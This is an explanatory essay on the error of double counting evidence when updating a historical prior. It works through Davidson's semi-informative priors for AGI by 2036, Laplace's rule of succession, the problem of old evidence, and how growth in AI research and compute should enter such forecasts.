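# Double counting evidence already built into a historical prior when forecasting AI

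## Base rates, priors and updates in AI forecasting

Double counting is the error of updating on a fact as if it were new when the starting probability already reflects all or part of it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence are prone to this error because many of them start from how often comparable things happened in the past. The forecaster then adjusts that first estimate for facts about AI, such as the fast growth of investment or the decades in which nobody succeeded. If the historical cases shared those features, the adjustment counts them a second time. The error can make AI look nearer or more distant, or riskier or safer, than the evidence supports.

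### From a base rate to an updated probability

A base rate is how often an event happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose 20 past research projects resemble a new one, and 4 of them reached their goal within ten years. The base rate is 20%. A forecaster who knows nothing else relevant about the new project can use 20% as the prior, the probability before considering a given piece of evidence.

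A prior is prior only to some particular piece of evidence. The 20% above already rests on a good deal of information, because the forecaster picked those 20 projects for their similarity to the new one, perhaps in field, funding or ambition. A prior's background information is all the facts it rests on, whether or not anyone has written them down.

The arithmetic of an update is simplest in odds: the probability that something happens, divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. New evidence enters through a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then takes a short form:

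odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the new project has a working prototype after two years. Among the 20 past projects, 3 of the 4 that succeeded had a prototype that early (75%), as did 4 of the 16 that failed (25%). The likelihood ratio is 75/25, or 3, so the odds of success rise from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Without a prototype, the ratio would be 25/75, or 1/3, and the probability would fall to 1/13, or about 8%.

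Simple counting gives the same answer. Seven of the 20 projects had an early prototype, and three of those seven, or 43%, succeeded. So the forecaster can either apply a likelihood ratio for the prototype or narrow the reference class to projects with prototypes, but doing both would count the prototype twice.

### Laplace's rule of succession

There is no such table of successes and failures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. Nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020, so a naive base rate of successes per year would have put the chance of success the next year at zero, which is clearly unreasonable for an unfinished research effort.

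The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse of this problem when he asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. His result, the rule of succession, is that after s successes in t trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(t + 2). One way to remember the rule is to imagine one extra success and one extra failure before the real trials begin, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains with diagrams.

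Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI as a first attempt. A trial is a calendar year, and the count begins in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth gathering from which people usually date the field of AI. That makes 64 failed trials by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. Sixteen more trials follow by the end of 2036. The chance that all of them fail is

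65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/81, or 20%. (The product that Davidson printed runs one factor too far, to 81/82, but the rounded answer is the same.)

The 20% is close to a ratio of durations. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 are a fifth of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036, and the only fact about AI used in the calculation is its age.

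Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule was that it starts out far too optimistic. It gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so someone applying it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The initial optimism still raises the forecast after 64 failures, since a less optimistic starting point would also have given a lower probability for 2036.

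The ten-year figure for 1956 also depends on how time is divided, even though the division changes nothing about the world. It is 91% with yearly trials, 99% with monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials. The 2036 figure barely changes (monthly trials still give 20%), so most of its error comes from the 50% starting point.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy was to keep the idea of repeated trials but use some common sense and some history to set the starting point. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual figures on the inputs to AI research, plus the news that AGI has not arrived, and asked what probability that person should give to AGI by some later year. Davidson called the answer a semi-informative prior because it uses more information than Laplace's rule does but leaves out what AI systems can do.

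Four inputs fix the answer. The most important is the first-trial probability: the chance of success assigned to the first trial, before any failure has come in. For calendar-year trials Davidson looked at four reference classes:

- Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Davidson listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years, and derived a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Davidson regarded this class as the most informative.
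- Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society. These are rare, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. The data here are the best of the four, but a conjecture is not much like AGI.
- Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If the method gave each of these a high chance, it would predict an implausible flood of breakthroughs, so Davidson used this class as a check and drew from it a ceiling of 1/100.

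Davidson settled on 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and described all the supporting arguments as fairly weak. (Readers of Epoch AI's summary will find 4% there as the first-trial probability. That appears to be a slip, as 4% is roughly the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

The number of virtual successes governs how fast failures pull the estimate down. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N, the number of virtual successes as v and the number of failures so far as n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then

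1/(N + n/v)

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, with N = 100, then after 50 failures the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. A small number of virtual successes, v, suits someone who thinks the task is either very easy or very hard and will soon find out which, while a large v suits someone who already knows fairly precisely how hard it is. Davidson thought neither extreme fitted AGI and mostly used v = 1. This also makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret, because it implies a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

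The start-time is the date from which failed trials count. Davidson mainly used 1956, but also considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to that of the human brain first became affordable. The trial definition says what one trial is: a calendar year, a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute behind any one AI system. (Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into developing a system.)

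With one virtual success, the whole calculation reduces to a single fraction. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Over m further trials the terms cancel as they did for Laplace, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1) as the chance that every one of them fails. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

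P(success within m further trials) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

For N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's 16/81, or about 20%, so the drop to 4.2% comes entirely from the lower first-trial probability. The formula also lets us restate the inputs in terms that are easier to judge. Believing in 1956 that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years amounts to choosing N = 301, which is how the most informative reference class led to the 1/300 estimate.

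Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of N moves the 2036 figure from 1.5% (for 1/1000) to 8.9% (for 1/100). The start time matters much less at the central value. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 reduces the number of failures from 64 to 20 but raises the figure only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

The model unrealistically assumes that the underlying chance of success is the same in every trial. As failures accumulate, the estimate of that chance can only fall, so the model makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later one. Yet AGI surely had a better chance of appearing in 1970 than in 1957. To test how much this matters, Davidson modelled AGI as requiring a set of independent achievements, while holding fixed the probability of AGI within the first 100 years. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred,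 because probability shifted from early years to later ones. After the first 50 years, a version with ten sequential steps gave yearly probabilities within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

So the assumption seems tolerable for a rough prior, but only without good evidence about how many pieces of AGI are missing. These variants take into account only that AGI is unfinished. A forecaster with good evidence that many pieces were missing could end up with a much lower number.

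### The 2021 results

Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020.

| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% rise in largest compute used | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Overall, weighing the three | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central figures rise down the table largely because research effort and compute were growing quickly, and faster growth means more trials per year. The figure jumps to 15% partly because Davidson put half the weight for compute trials on a late start-time, which discards most of the earlier failures. Without that step, the central figure would have been nearer 10%. The rows therefore differ in more than the definition of a trial.

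For the overall figure, Davidson gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then used Bayes' theorem to reduce the weight of versions of the model that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability, since AGI had not appeared. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Davidson stressed that the inputs were subjective and that others using the same framework would get different results.

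These forecasts date from 2021, and some prominent forecasts now give much earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A month later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. However, an expert panel surveyed that spring gave a median of 2050 for a demanding definition of AGI, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

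Davidson's 8% already includes a projection of compute out to 2036, and its most influential reference class consists of technologies that looked feasible. Someone who starts from the 8% today will probably want to raise it because compute has grown enormously and many experts regard AGI as achievable, but doing so may count the same evidence twice. The forecaster first has to work out which facts the 8% doesn't already reflect.

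## What counts as counting evidence twice

A prior such as Davidson's 8% is a conditional probability. Let H be the hypothesis (here, AGI by the end of 2036) and B the background information. The prior is P(H | B), the probability of H given B. A further piece of evidence, E, should change the odds by the conditional likelihood ratio, which treats everything in B as known:

conditional likelihood ratio = P(E | H and B) / P(E | not-H and B)

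Suppose the background information B already includes the evidence E. Then E has probability 1 given B, whether the hypothesis H is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. The odds on H should not change, and multiplying them by any other number counts E twice. Holcblat and Grønneberg (2018), in *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data*, derived the same result for a whole data set, showing that applying Bayes' theorem to the same data a second time does not change the answer.

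The rule is easiest to follow when someone keeps track of the evidence the prior already includes. Mortera and Dawid (2008) point out in *Probability and evidence* that in a criminal trial every probability has to be conditional on the evidence the court has already heard, and that the "prior" for the next item may already reflect earlier updates. A forecaster who takes a base rate from a table of past cases usually has no record of what went into it.

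### A symptom counted twice

Suppose 10% of patients who come to a clinic with a cough have a certain disease. A doctor sees a new patient with a cough and starts from 10%. The doctor then reads that a cough is four times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, and multiplies the odds of 1/9 by 4. That gives odds of 4/9, a probability of 31%. But the 10% already describes people with a cough, so the right answer is still 10%.

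The ratio of 4 may be perfectly accurate. It just belongs with a different starting point, as the figures for an imaginary town show.

| | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 100 | 3,600 |
| Residents with a cough | 40 | 360 |
| Residents with a fever | 60 | 540 |
| Residents with both | 30 | 180 |

Across the whole town, the odds of having the disease are 1/36, a probability of 2.7%. A cough affects 40% of people with the disease and 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 4, and 1/36 × 4 gives the clinic's odds of 1/9. A doctor who applies the ratio again in effect multiplies the town's odds by 16. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, describe the general error as treating one piece of evidence as if it were two independent pieces, which squares its likelihood ratio.

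The final odds are therefore wrong by exactly the ratio the doctor misapplied. A ratio of 4 makes them four times too high, and a ratio of 1/4, for a symptom that counts against the disease, makes them four times too low. *Clinical classification in low back pain* gives a routine example in which a 30% starting probability and a finding with a ratio of 2 yield 46%. That is correct only if 30% is the rate among patients not yet examined for that finding.

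The overlap is harder to spot when the prior comes from judgement. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who says that, given an expensive earring and some strands of hair at the scene, the most plausible culprit is a rich lady who was visiting the manor. If the detective then cites the earring as further support, the detective is counting it twice. The evidence may also have shaped the list of suspects, since the detective leaves out people who would have looked more suspicious had the evidence been different.

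### Partial overlap

Many facts overlap with a prior only in part. The chain rule of probability covers these cases. For two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2,

ratio for E1 and E2 together = ratio for E1 × ratio for E2 given E1

If the prior already reflects E1, the forecaster should apply only the last term, P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not-H and E1).

In the imaginary town, fever on its own also has a ratio of 4, because it affects 60% of residents with the disease and 15% of the others. But among residents with a cough, fever affects 75% of those with the disease (30 of 40) and 50% of those without it (180 of 360), so its ratio is only 1.5. A doctor who starts from 10% for a coughing patient and then finds a fever should move to odds of 1/6, or 14%. This matches the direct count, since 30 of the 210 residents with both symptoms have the disease. Using fever's standalone ratio of 4 would again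 give 31%.

At one extreme, everyone with a cough also has a fever, so fever adds no information once the doctor knows about the cough, and its conditional ratio is 1. At the other extreme, knowing about the cough doesn't change the probability of fever among people with the disease, or among people without it. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It makes fever's conditional ratio equal to its standalone ratio, so the doctor can multiply the standalone ratios for cough and fever.

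Conditional independence has to hold both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, considered the second condition much less plausible. Johnson's example is a quantity measured by two instruments with independent errors. If the true value is 5, the two readings vary independently around 5. But if we know only that the true value is not 5, the readings still tend to agree, because both depend on the true value. A hypothesis of the form "not-H" usually combines many different possibilities in this way. Johnson also proved that if three or more rival hypotheses cover every possibility, and the evidence is independent both given each hypothesis and given its negation, then for each hypothesis, at most one piece of evidence can change its probability.

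When new evidence partly overlaps with evidence already counted, its correct ratio can fall outside the range between 1 and its standalone ratio. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* gives an example in which a theory starts at 50%. Evidence E alone would raise it to 70%, and evidence F alone would raise it to 90%, but both together raise it only to 80%. So E has a ratio of 7/3 for someone who has not heard F, but a ratio of 4/9 for someone who has, which means E then counts against the theory.

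The conditional ratio can also exceed the standalone ratio. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first. If cough and fever were correlated only among people with the disease, the conditional ratio for fever in the town would be 75%/15%, or 5.

### Base-rate neglect and correlated evidence

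Base-rate neglect is nearly the reverse of double counting, because it means judging by the new evidence alone. Mortera and Dawid discuss the trial of Sally Clark for killing her two babies, in which a medical expert put the probability that both would die of natural causes at one in 73 million. One can't judge her guilt from that number without comparing it with how rarely a parent kills two babies.

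Base-rate neglect and double counting are connected in practice. The usual advice against base-rate neglect is to start from past cases that closely resemble the new one. But the closer the resemblance, the more features of the new case the prior already reflects, and the fewer are left to justify an update.

Correlated evidence poses a problem more like double counting, but the overlap is between two new pieces of evidence, neither of which is reflected in the prior. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* examined five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. If the results had been independent given each patient's true condition, about 49 patients should have tested positive on all five. Instead, 69 did, so multiplying five separate likelihood ratios could have been seriously misleading. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using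 Bayesian latent class analysis* handled a similar problem with the chain rule, conditioning each test's accuracy on the results of earlier tests.

Mathematically, this is the same problem as double counting, because the first test result becomes part of the background information once the doctor updates on it. In practice, a doctor with two test results can study how they overlap, but a forecaster may not know what evidence the prior already includes.

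### The problem of old evidence

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, drew a troubling conclusion from the fact that known evidence has a ratio of 1. In 1915 Einstein argued for a new theory of gravity from an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury: the point at which the planet comes closest to the sun shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not account for. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century. If e is the anomaly and T the theory, then P(e) = 1 and P(e | T) = 1, so Bayes' theorem gives

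P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T)

Physicists at the time thought the anomaly strongly supported the theory, and surely they were right, yet by this reasoning it could not support the theory at all.

A ratio of 1 is correct in the clinic because the 10% came from patients with a cough. It looks wrong here because nobody had used Mercury's orbit to set a probability for Einstein's theory before the theory existed.

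Philosophers disagree about the remedy. One proposal is to use the probability that a scientist would have held without knowing about the anomaly. Glymour doubted that any such number exists, because belief in the anomaly had built up gradually through three rounds of calculation between the mid-nineteenth century and 1912. Another is that Einstein did learn something new, namely that the theory implies the anomaly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes several difficulties with this. For example, a physics student may hear about that implication before learning anything else about the theory. The student then has no later discovery to update on, but still has good reason to lose confidence in Newton's theory. Jefferys argues in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour made an elementary error, and Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?*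 that ordinary Bayesian theory already contains a straightforward solution.

Eells draws a distinction that is probably the most useful contribution for forecasting. A fact confirms a hypothesis when someone learns the fact and becomes more confident in the hypothesis. Afterwards it cannot raise that person's confidence again, but it remains part of the evidence. So a forecaster can cite a fact as one of the reasons for a prior of 8% but cannot justify raising the prior because of that fact.

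### Calibrating and confirming a model with the same data

Climate scientists often leave a quantity in a model open, such as the cooling effect of aerosols (small particles in the air), and then choose the value that best fits past temperatures. Many of them hold that these temperatures cannot then count in the model's favour, but Steele and Werndl argued that they can. A model with an open quantity is a family of specific versions, each with its own prior probability. A single use of the data raises the probability of some versions relative to others, which is calibration, and may also favour the whole family over a rival family, which is confirmation.

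Suppose a model has four equally probable versions, under which the probability of the observed data is 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The average is 20%. If the data have a probability of 5% under every version of a rival model, the likelihood ratio between the two models is 4. The same data also raise the best version's probability within its model from 25% to 50%. Both calculations are correct. The scientist would count the data twice by recalculating the average with the updated probabilities, which would give 27.5% and a ratio of 5.5.

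Steele and Werndl found published work in which the same data were legitimately used twice. Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that include both natural and human influences with models that include only human ones. The versions that best fitted past temperatures all came from the first group, and the same temperatures halved the plausible range for the aerosol effect.

The defence assumes that the prior probabilities of the versions do not already reflect the data. That may be doubtful if scientists dropped many badly fitting models before the comparison. The defence also relies on one account of confirmation. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, found that cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from the fitting, supports parts of the traditional rule against using data twice. The same issue arises when Davidson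 reweights rival models because AGI has not yet been developed.

### Priors estimated from data

Empirical Bayes is harder to classify. The textbook chapter *The empirical Bayes approach* describes the method as using the observed data to estimate the prior and then treating the prior as known.

A forecaster does something similar by including AI in its own reference class. Suppose ten research fields each had ten early goals. AI reached eight of its goals, and the other nine fields reached four on average. The average is 4.4 with AI and 4 without it. If the forecaster starts from 4.4 and then updates on AI's eight, the forecaster counts AI's record somewhat more than once. If there were 100 fields and the other 99 still averaged four, the average with AI would be 4.04, and the overlap would hardly matter.

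Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, side with the critics. They quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who reportedly said that the only thing worse than a frequentist (a statistician who does without priors) is an empirical Bayesian. Besides philosophical objections, they raise two practical ones. The method tends to give uncertainty ranges that are too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated prior, and its answer depends on the technique used to estimate that prior. Lindley and John Deely developed an alternative, a hierarchical model, which puts a further prior on the unknown features of the first one and updates everything together. In such a model, the prior for each case in effect comes only from the other cases, so no case's record counts twice.

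The statistician I. J. Good was more forgiving of empirical Bayes. According to Polson and colleagues, he regarded it as an approximation to the hierarchical model that works well with many cases but can fail badly with few. *Bayes and Empirical Bayes* supports the claim that it works well with many cases by showing mathematically that, under certain conditions, the method picks out the best settings for the prior as data accumulate. But *Can you use data to choose your prior?* (2023) points out that the method is useful only if the analyst has restricted the candidate priors beforehand. Without that restriction, the best-fitting prior would concentrate on whatever value the data favour.

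Good's defence is not very reassuring for AI forecasts, whose reference classes tend to be small. Davidson's most informative one had 11 examples.

### How to establish that an update is double counting

An accusation of double counting against a particular forecast needs four premises:

1. The forecaster's prior rests on an identifiable base rate or judgement.
2. The fact that the forecaster now cites was also true of the past cases, or was available to whoever made the judgement.
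3. That fact influenced the prior.
4. The forecaster's likelihood ratio does not allow for the overlap.

If all four are true, the forecaster has counted the fact at least partly twice.

The first premise is easy to check for a published model with explicit inputs, but much harder to check when a forecaster gives a probability and justifies it with a base rate only afterwards. Some forecasters also blend several reference classes. If only one of those classes includes the fact, the overlap is limited to the weight that class received.

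Whether the second premise holds depends largely on how one describes the fact. Nearly every field in the reference class may have attracted a lot of funding. But if AI attracts ten times as much as those fields did, the prior can reflect their ordinary level of funding without reflecting the additional funding AI receives.

When a feature was common but not universal among past cases, finding it in a new case can raise the forecast only by a limited amount. Suppose that 10 of 100 past projects succeeded and 90 of the 100 had generous funding. Even if all 10 successes were well funded, the success rate among well-funded projects is only 10/90, or 11%. In general, learning that a new case has a feature can multiply the base rate by at most 1 divided by the share of past cases that had it. A feature shared by half the cases can at most double the base rate. Someone who doubles the forecast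 because of a feature that 90% of the cases shared must be using a ratio inconsistent with that reference class.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a forecaster may know a fact that has no effect on the prior. A doctor who sees a coughing patient but starts from the town-wide figure of 2.7% is right to multiply the odds by 4, because that figure doesn't depend on the patient's cough, even though the doctor knew about it from the start. Glymour's derivation gives a different answer only because its probabilities reflect everything a person believes, so any known fact has probability 1, whereas a base rate usually reflects far less than the forecaster knows.

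Davidson, for example, knew in 2021 what AI systems could do, but designed the prior to leave that knowledge out. If that worked, someone who later updates on those abilities is not double counting. It is hard to be sure it worked completely, because Davidson chose 1/300 from a wide range by judgement, and a general impression of recent progress could have affected the choice.

If the base rate came from counting past cases, one can test whether a feature influenced it by comparing cases that had the feature with cases that didn't. If both groups succeeded equally often, the feature did not affect the base rate, but it also gives no reason to change the forecast. If the groups differ and most of the cases had the feature, the third premise is well supported. If every case had it, the comparison has to come from outside the reference class, just as the clinic's doctor needs figures for people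 without a cough. If the prior came from judgement, there are no cases to count, and forecasters' reports of what they would have thought without a certain fact are fairly weak evidence of its influence.

Critics can easily overlook the fourth premise. A doctor who multiplies by 1.5 for a fever in a coughing patient has already allowed for the overlap between the two symptoms, so it would be wrong to object that they go together. Whether such an objection holds depends on which comparison produced the ratio. If the prior comes from well-funded research fields and the ratio comes from comparing well-funded technologies with technologies in general, multiplying them counts the funding twice. A ratio that compares successes with failures within the reference class avoids this.

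## Growth in research and computing power

AI research has grown quickly since 1956, and the computing power behind its largest systems has grown even faster. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's yearly rate of 1/300 may want to raise it to account for this growth. Whether that counts growth twice depends on how fast the comparison fields behind the 1/300 were growing. If they typically grew by 4% a year, the rate already reflects that growth, and only AI's growth beyond 4% is not yet counted.

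### Counting percentage increases

The second version of Davidson's model defines a trial as a 1% rise in total researcher-years. Going from 10,000 researcher-years to 10,100 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work.

A simpler rule would give every researcher-year the same chance of success. In the notes to the edition on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson says he rejected it because it puts almost all the probability within one or two factors of ten of effort, while he was unsure even of the order of magnitude AGI will take. When effort grows exponentially, that range covers only about 20 years. He adds that research tends to have diminishing returns.

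The percentage rule follows from a common economic model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Technology then advances at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, ideas become harder to find. Adding up progress over time gives, for φ below 1,

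A = k × R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

where R is the total of researcher-years so far and k is another constant. Each 1% rise in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. With φ = 1/2, for example, m is 2 and the rise in A is 2.01%. If every 1% advance in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does every 1% rise in R.

There is good evidence that φ is below 1, because the number of researchers rose exponentially during the twentieth century while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. The assumption that every 1% advance has an equal chance of success is more of a judgement. Davidson defends it by arguing that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each 1% of progress.

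If each 1% rise counts as one trial, a field that grows at a constant rate has the same number of trials every year. Growth of 4.3% a year produces about 4.2 trials, and growth of 11% produces about 10.5. A forecaster can therefore convert a yearly chance of success into a chance per 1% rise if they know the growth rate assumed in the yearly figure.

### AI's growth against that of other fields

Davidson's conversion uses an expected growth rate, g_exp, and an actual one, g_act. The expected rate is how fast a field's total researcher-years would have to grow for the calendar-year probabilities to seem reasonable, and the actual rate is how fast AI's total grows. He sets the chance of success per 1% rise in researcher-years so that a field growing at g_exp has the same probability as under the calendar-year approach. If AI's total grows faster than g_exp, there are more trials each year and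 the probability of AGI is higher, while slower growth makes it lower.

In the central example, g_exp is 4.3%, g_act is 11% and the yearly first-trial probability is 1/300. That yearly figure implies even odds of success within 299 years. At 4.2 trials a year, 299 years contain about 1,265 trials. AI, at 10.5 trials a year, had about 671 failures between 1956 and 2020 and would have 168 more trials by 2036. The formula for one virtual success then gives

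168/(1,265 + 671 + 168) = 168/2,104

or about 8%. Davidson's own calculation gives 7.9%, against 4.2% with calendar-year trials.

If the comparison fields had grown by 8.6% a year, their 299 years would contain about 2,479 trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only 5.1%. If they had grown by 11%, like AI, the chance would fall back to 4.2%. The same comparison works for other first-trial probabilities.

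| First-trial probability (yearly) | Comparison fields grew 4.3% | Comparison fields grew 8.6% | Comparison fields grew 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 13% | 10% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

(The figures for 8.6% come from an appendix table that has 4.3% in its heading by mistake.)

The gaps between the columns show how much double counting would inflate the forecast. A forecaster who uses 4.3% when the comparison fields actually grew by 11% nearly doubles the odds of AGI by 2036, and none of that increase is justified. If the fields grew by 8.6%, some increase is justified, but the forecaster's odds are still about 1.6 times too high.

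### How much growth the yearly rate already contains

The accuracy of the 7.9% depends on the 4.3% that Davidson used for g_exp, which is the average growth in the effective number of researchers in all US research and development from 1930 to 2014. Davidson wrote that g_exp would ideally be the average growth of the research efforts behind the yearly rate, but he did not measure how fast his comparison fields had grown.

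This may be too low. An economy-wide total mostly reflects the largest fields, which may grow slowly. Davidson points out that 4.3% growth overall could result from a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8%. His most informative reference class also consists of successful efforts, and a field nearing an ambitious goal probably attracts more people than the average field.

But 4.3% could also be too high. The efforts in that reference class took a median of 75 years, so a typical one that had finished by 2020 must have begun by 1945. The number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially only since about 1950. If the comparison fields grew by just 3% a year, the same formula gives 9.7%, and using 4.3% would understate the effect of AI's growth. I guess the first problem is larger, but nobody can settle this without growth figures for the 11 efforts.

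AI's own growth rate is uncertain too. Davidson based the 11% on the AI Index, an annual statistical report, which found that peer-reviewed AI papers had increased by 11.4% a year over two decades. Other measures ranged from 3% (publications in the ten years to 2019, in OECD data) to 21% (attendance at the largest conferences from 2011 to 2018). Growth rates in that range give a 3.2% to 11% chance of AGI by 2036.

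It would also be better to measure both growth rates the same way. The 11% comes from a count of papers and the 4.3% from a count of researchers. If each AI researcher began to publish more papers, or if people began to label more of their work as AI, then part of the difference between the two rates is not extra research. The forecast would then be too high, for the same reason as if the comparison fields had grown faster than Davidson assumed.

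Davidson recognized this danger and advised giving more weight to calendar-year trials if the yearly probability had "already priced in" fast-growing inputs. That could happen if a forecaster expected such growth when choosing the probability, or "implicitly anchored off other R&D efforts where research effort grew unusually quickly". He said he had tried to avoid this and so did not think it mattered much for his own numbers.

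His attempt probably succeeded only in part. He supports the yearly rate in his most informative reference class partly by pointing out that several well-funded and prestigious organisations are explicitly trying to build AGI. Those organisations resulted from the same growth that the researcher-year version later adds. This suggests that the 1/300 rate already includes some of AI's unusual growth. It doesn't show that the whole increase from 4.2% to 7.9% is an error, since being well funded is not the same as growing by 11% a year.

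A forecaster who suspects this can either raise g_exp or give more weight to calendar-year trials. Raising g_exp is more exact, because it removes only the growth that the base rate contains. Doing both for the same reason would correct the error twice and make the forecast too low.

### More growth also means more failures

In the central example, having 2.5 times as many trials per year less than doubles the probability of success. The extra growth applies to the past as well as the future, so there were also more AI trials before 2020, all of which failed.

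The effect is clearest when the growth rate changes in only one of the two periods, while g_exp stays at 4.3% and the yearly rate stays at 1/300.

| | 4.3% growth after 2020 | 11% growth after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% growth before 2020 | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| 11% growth before 2020 | 3.4% | 8.0% |

In this model, growth in AI research up to 2020 makes early AGI less likely and only the growth expected afterwards makes it more likely, so a forecaster can't treat the field's fast growth as a single fact that favours early AGI. Fast growth that stopped in 2020 would make AGI by 2036 less likely than ordinary growth throughout.

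This also limits how much growth can raise the probability. If AI's growth rate were enormous in both periods, the 1,265 trials for even odds would become negligible, and the probability would approach the ratio of trials ahead to all trials since 1956, which is 16/80, or 20%, the same as under Laplace's rule. A forecaster who raises the calendar-year figure above 20% purely because AI research has grown at a steady, high rate must have left out some of the failures.

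### The compute path to 2036

Davidson would have preferred to define compute trials by the total compute used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast, so he chose the largest amount used for any one system. Under this definition, a system counts as a trial only if it uses more compute than any before it.

To convert between research and compute, he assumes in his central case that five doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years. Research growth of 4.3% a year then corresponds to compute growth of about 23% a year. The compute used for the largest system actually grew by an average of about 89% a year from 1956 to 2020. Over that period, the price of a unit of compute fell by a factor of 100 billion, and spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to about $4.6 million for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released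 in 2020.

It is hard to think of a comparison field with an input that grew by 89% a year for six decades, so the prior's yearly rate probably does not already include most of the growth in compute. Adjusting for that growth once is therefore easier to defend than adjusting for research, but adjusting for it again would count it twice.

The compute-based forecast already assumes a great deal of further growth. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall by another factor of 100 by 2036, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $100 million on a conservative view or $100 billion on an aggressive one. For the conservative case,

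3 × 10^23 × 100 × ($100 million/$4.6 million) = 6.5 × 10^26 operations

His overall estimate of 8% used $1 billion. The table shows what each assumption implies.

| Spending on the largest run in 2036 | Operations in 2036 | Average growth per year from 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6.5 × 10^26 | 1.6-fold | 7% |
| $1 billion | 6.5 × 10^27 | 1.9-fold | 9% |
| $100 billion | 6.5 × 10^29 | 2.5-fold | 12% |

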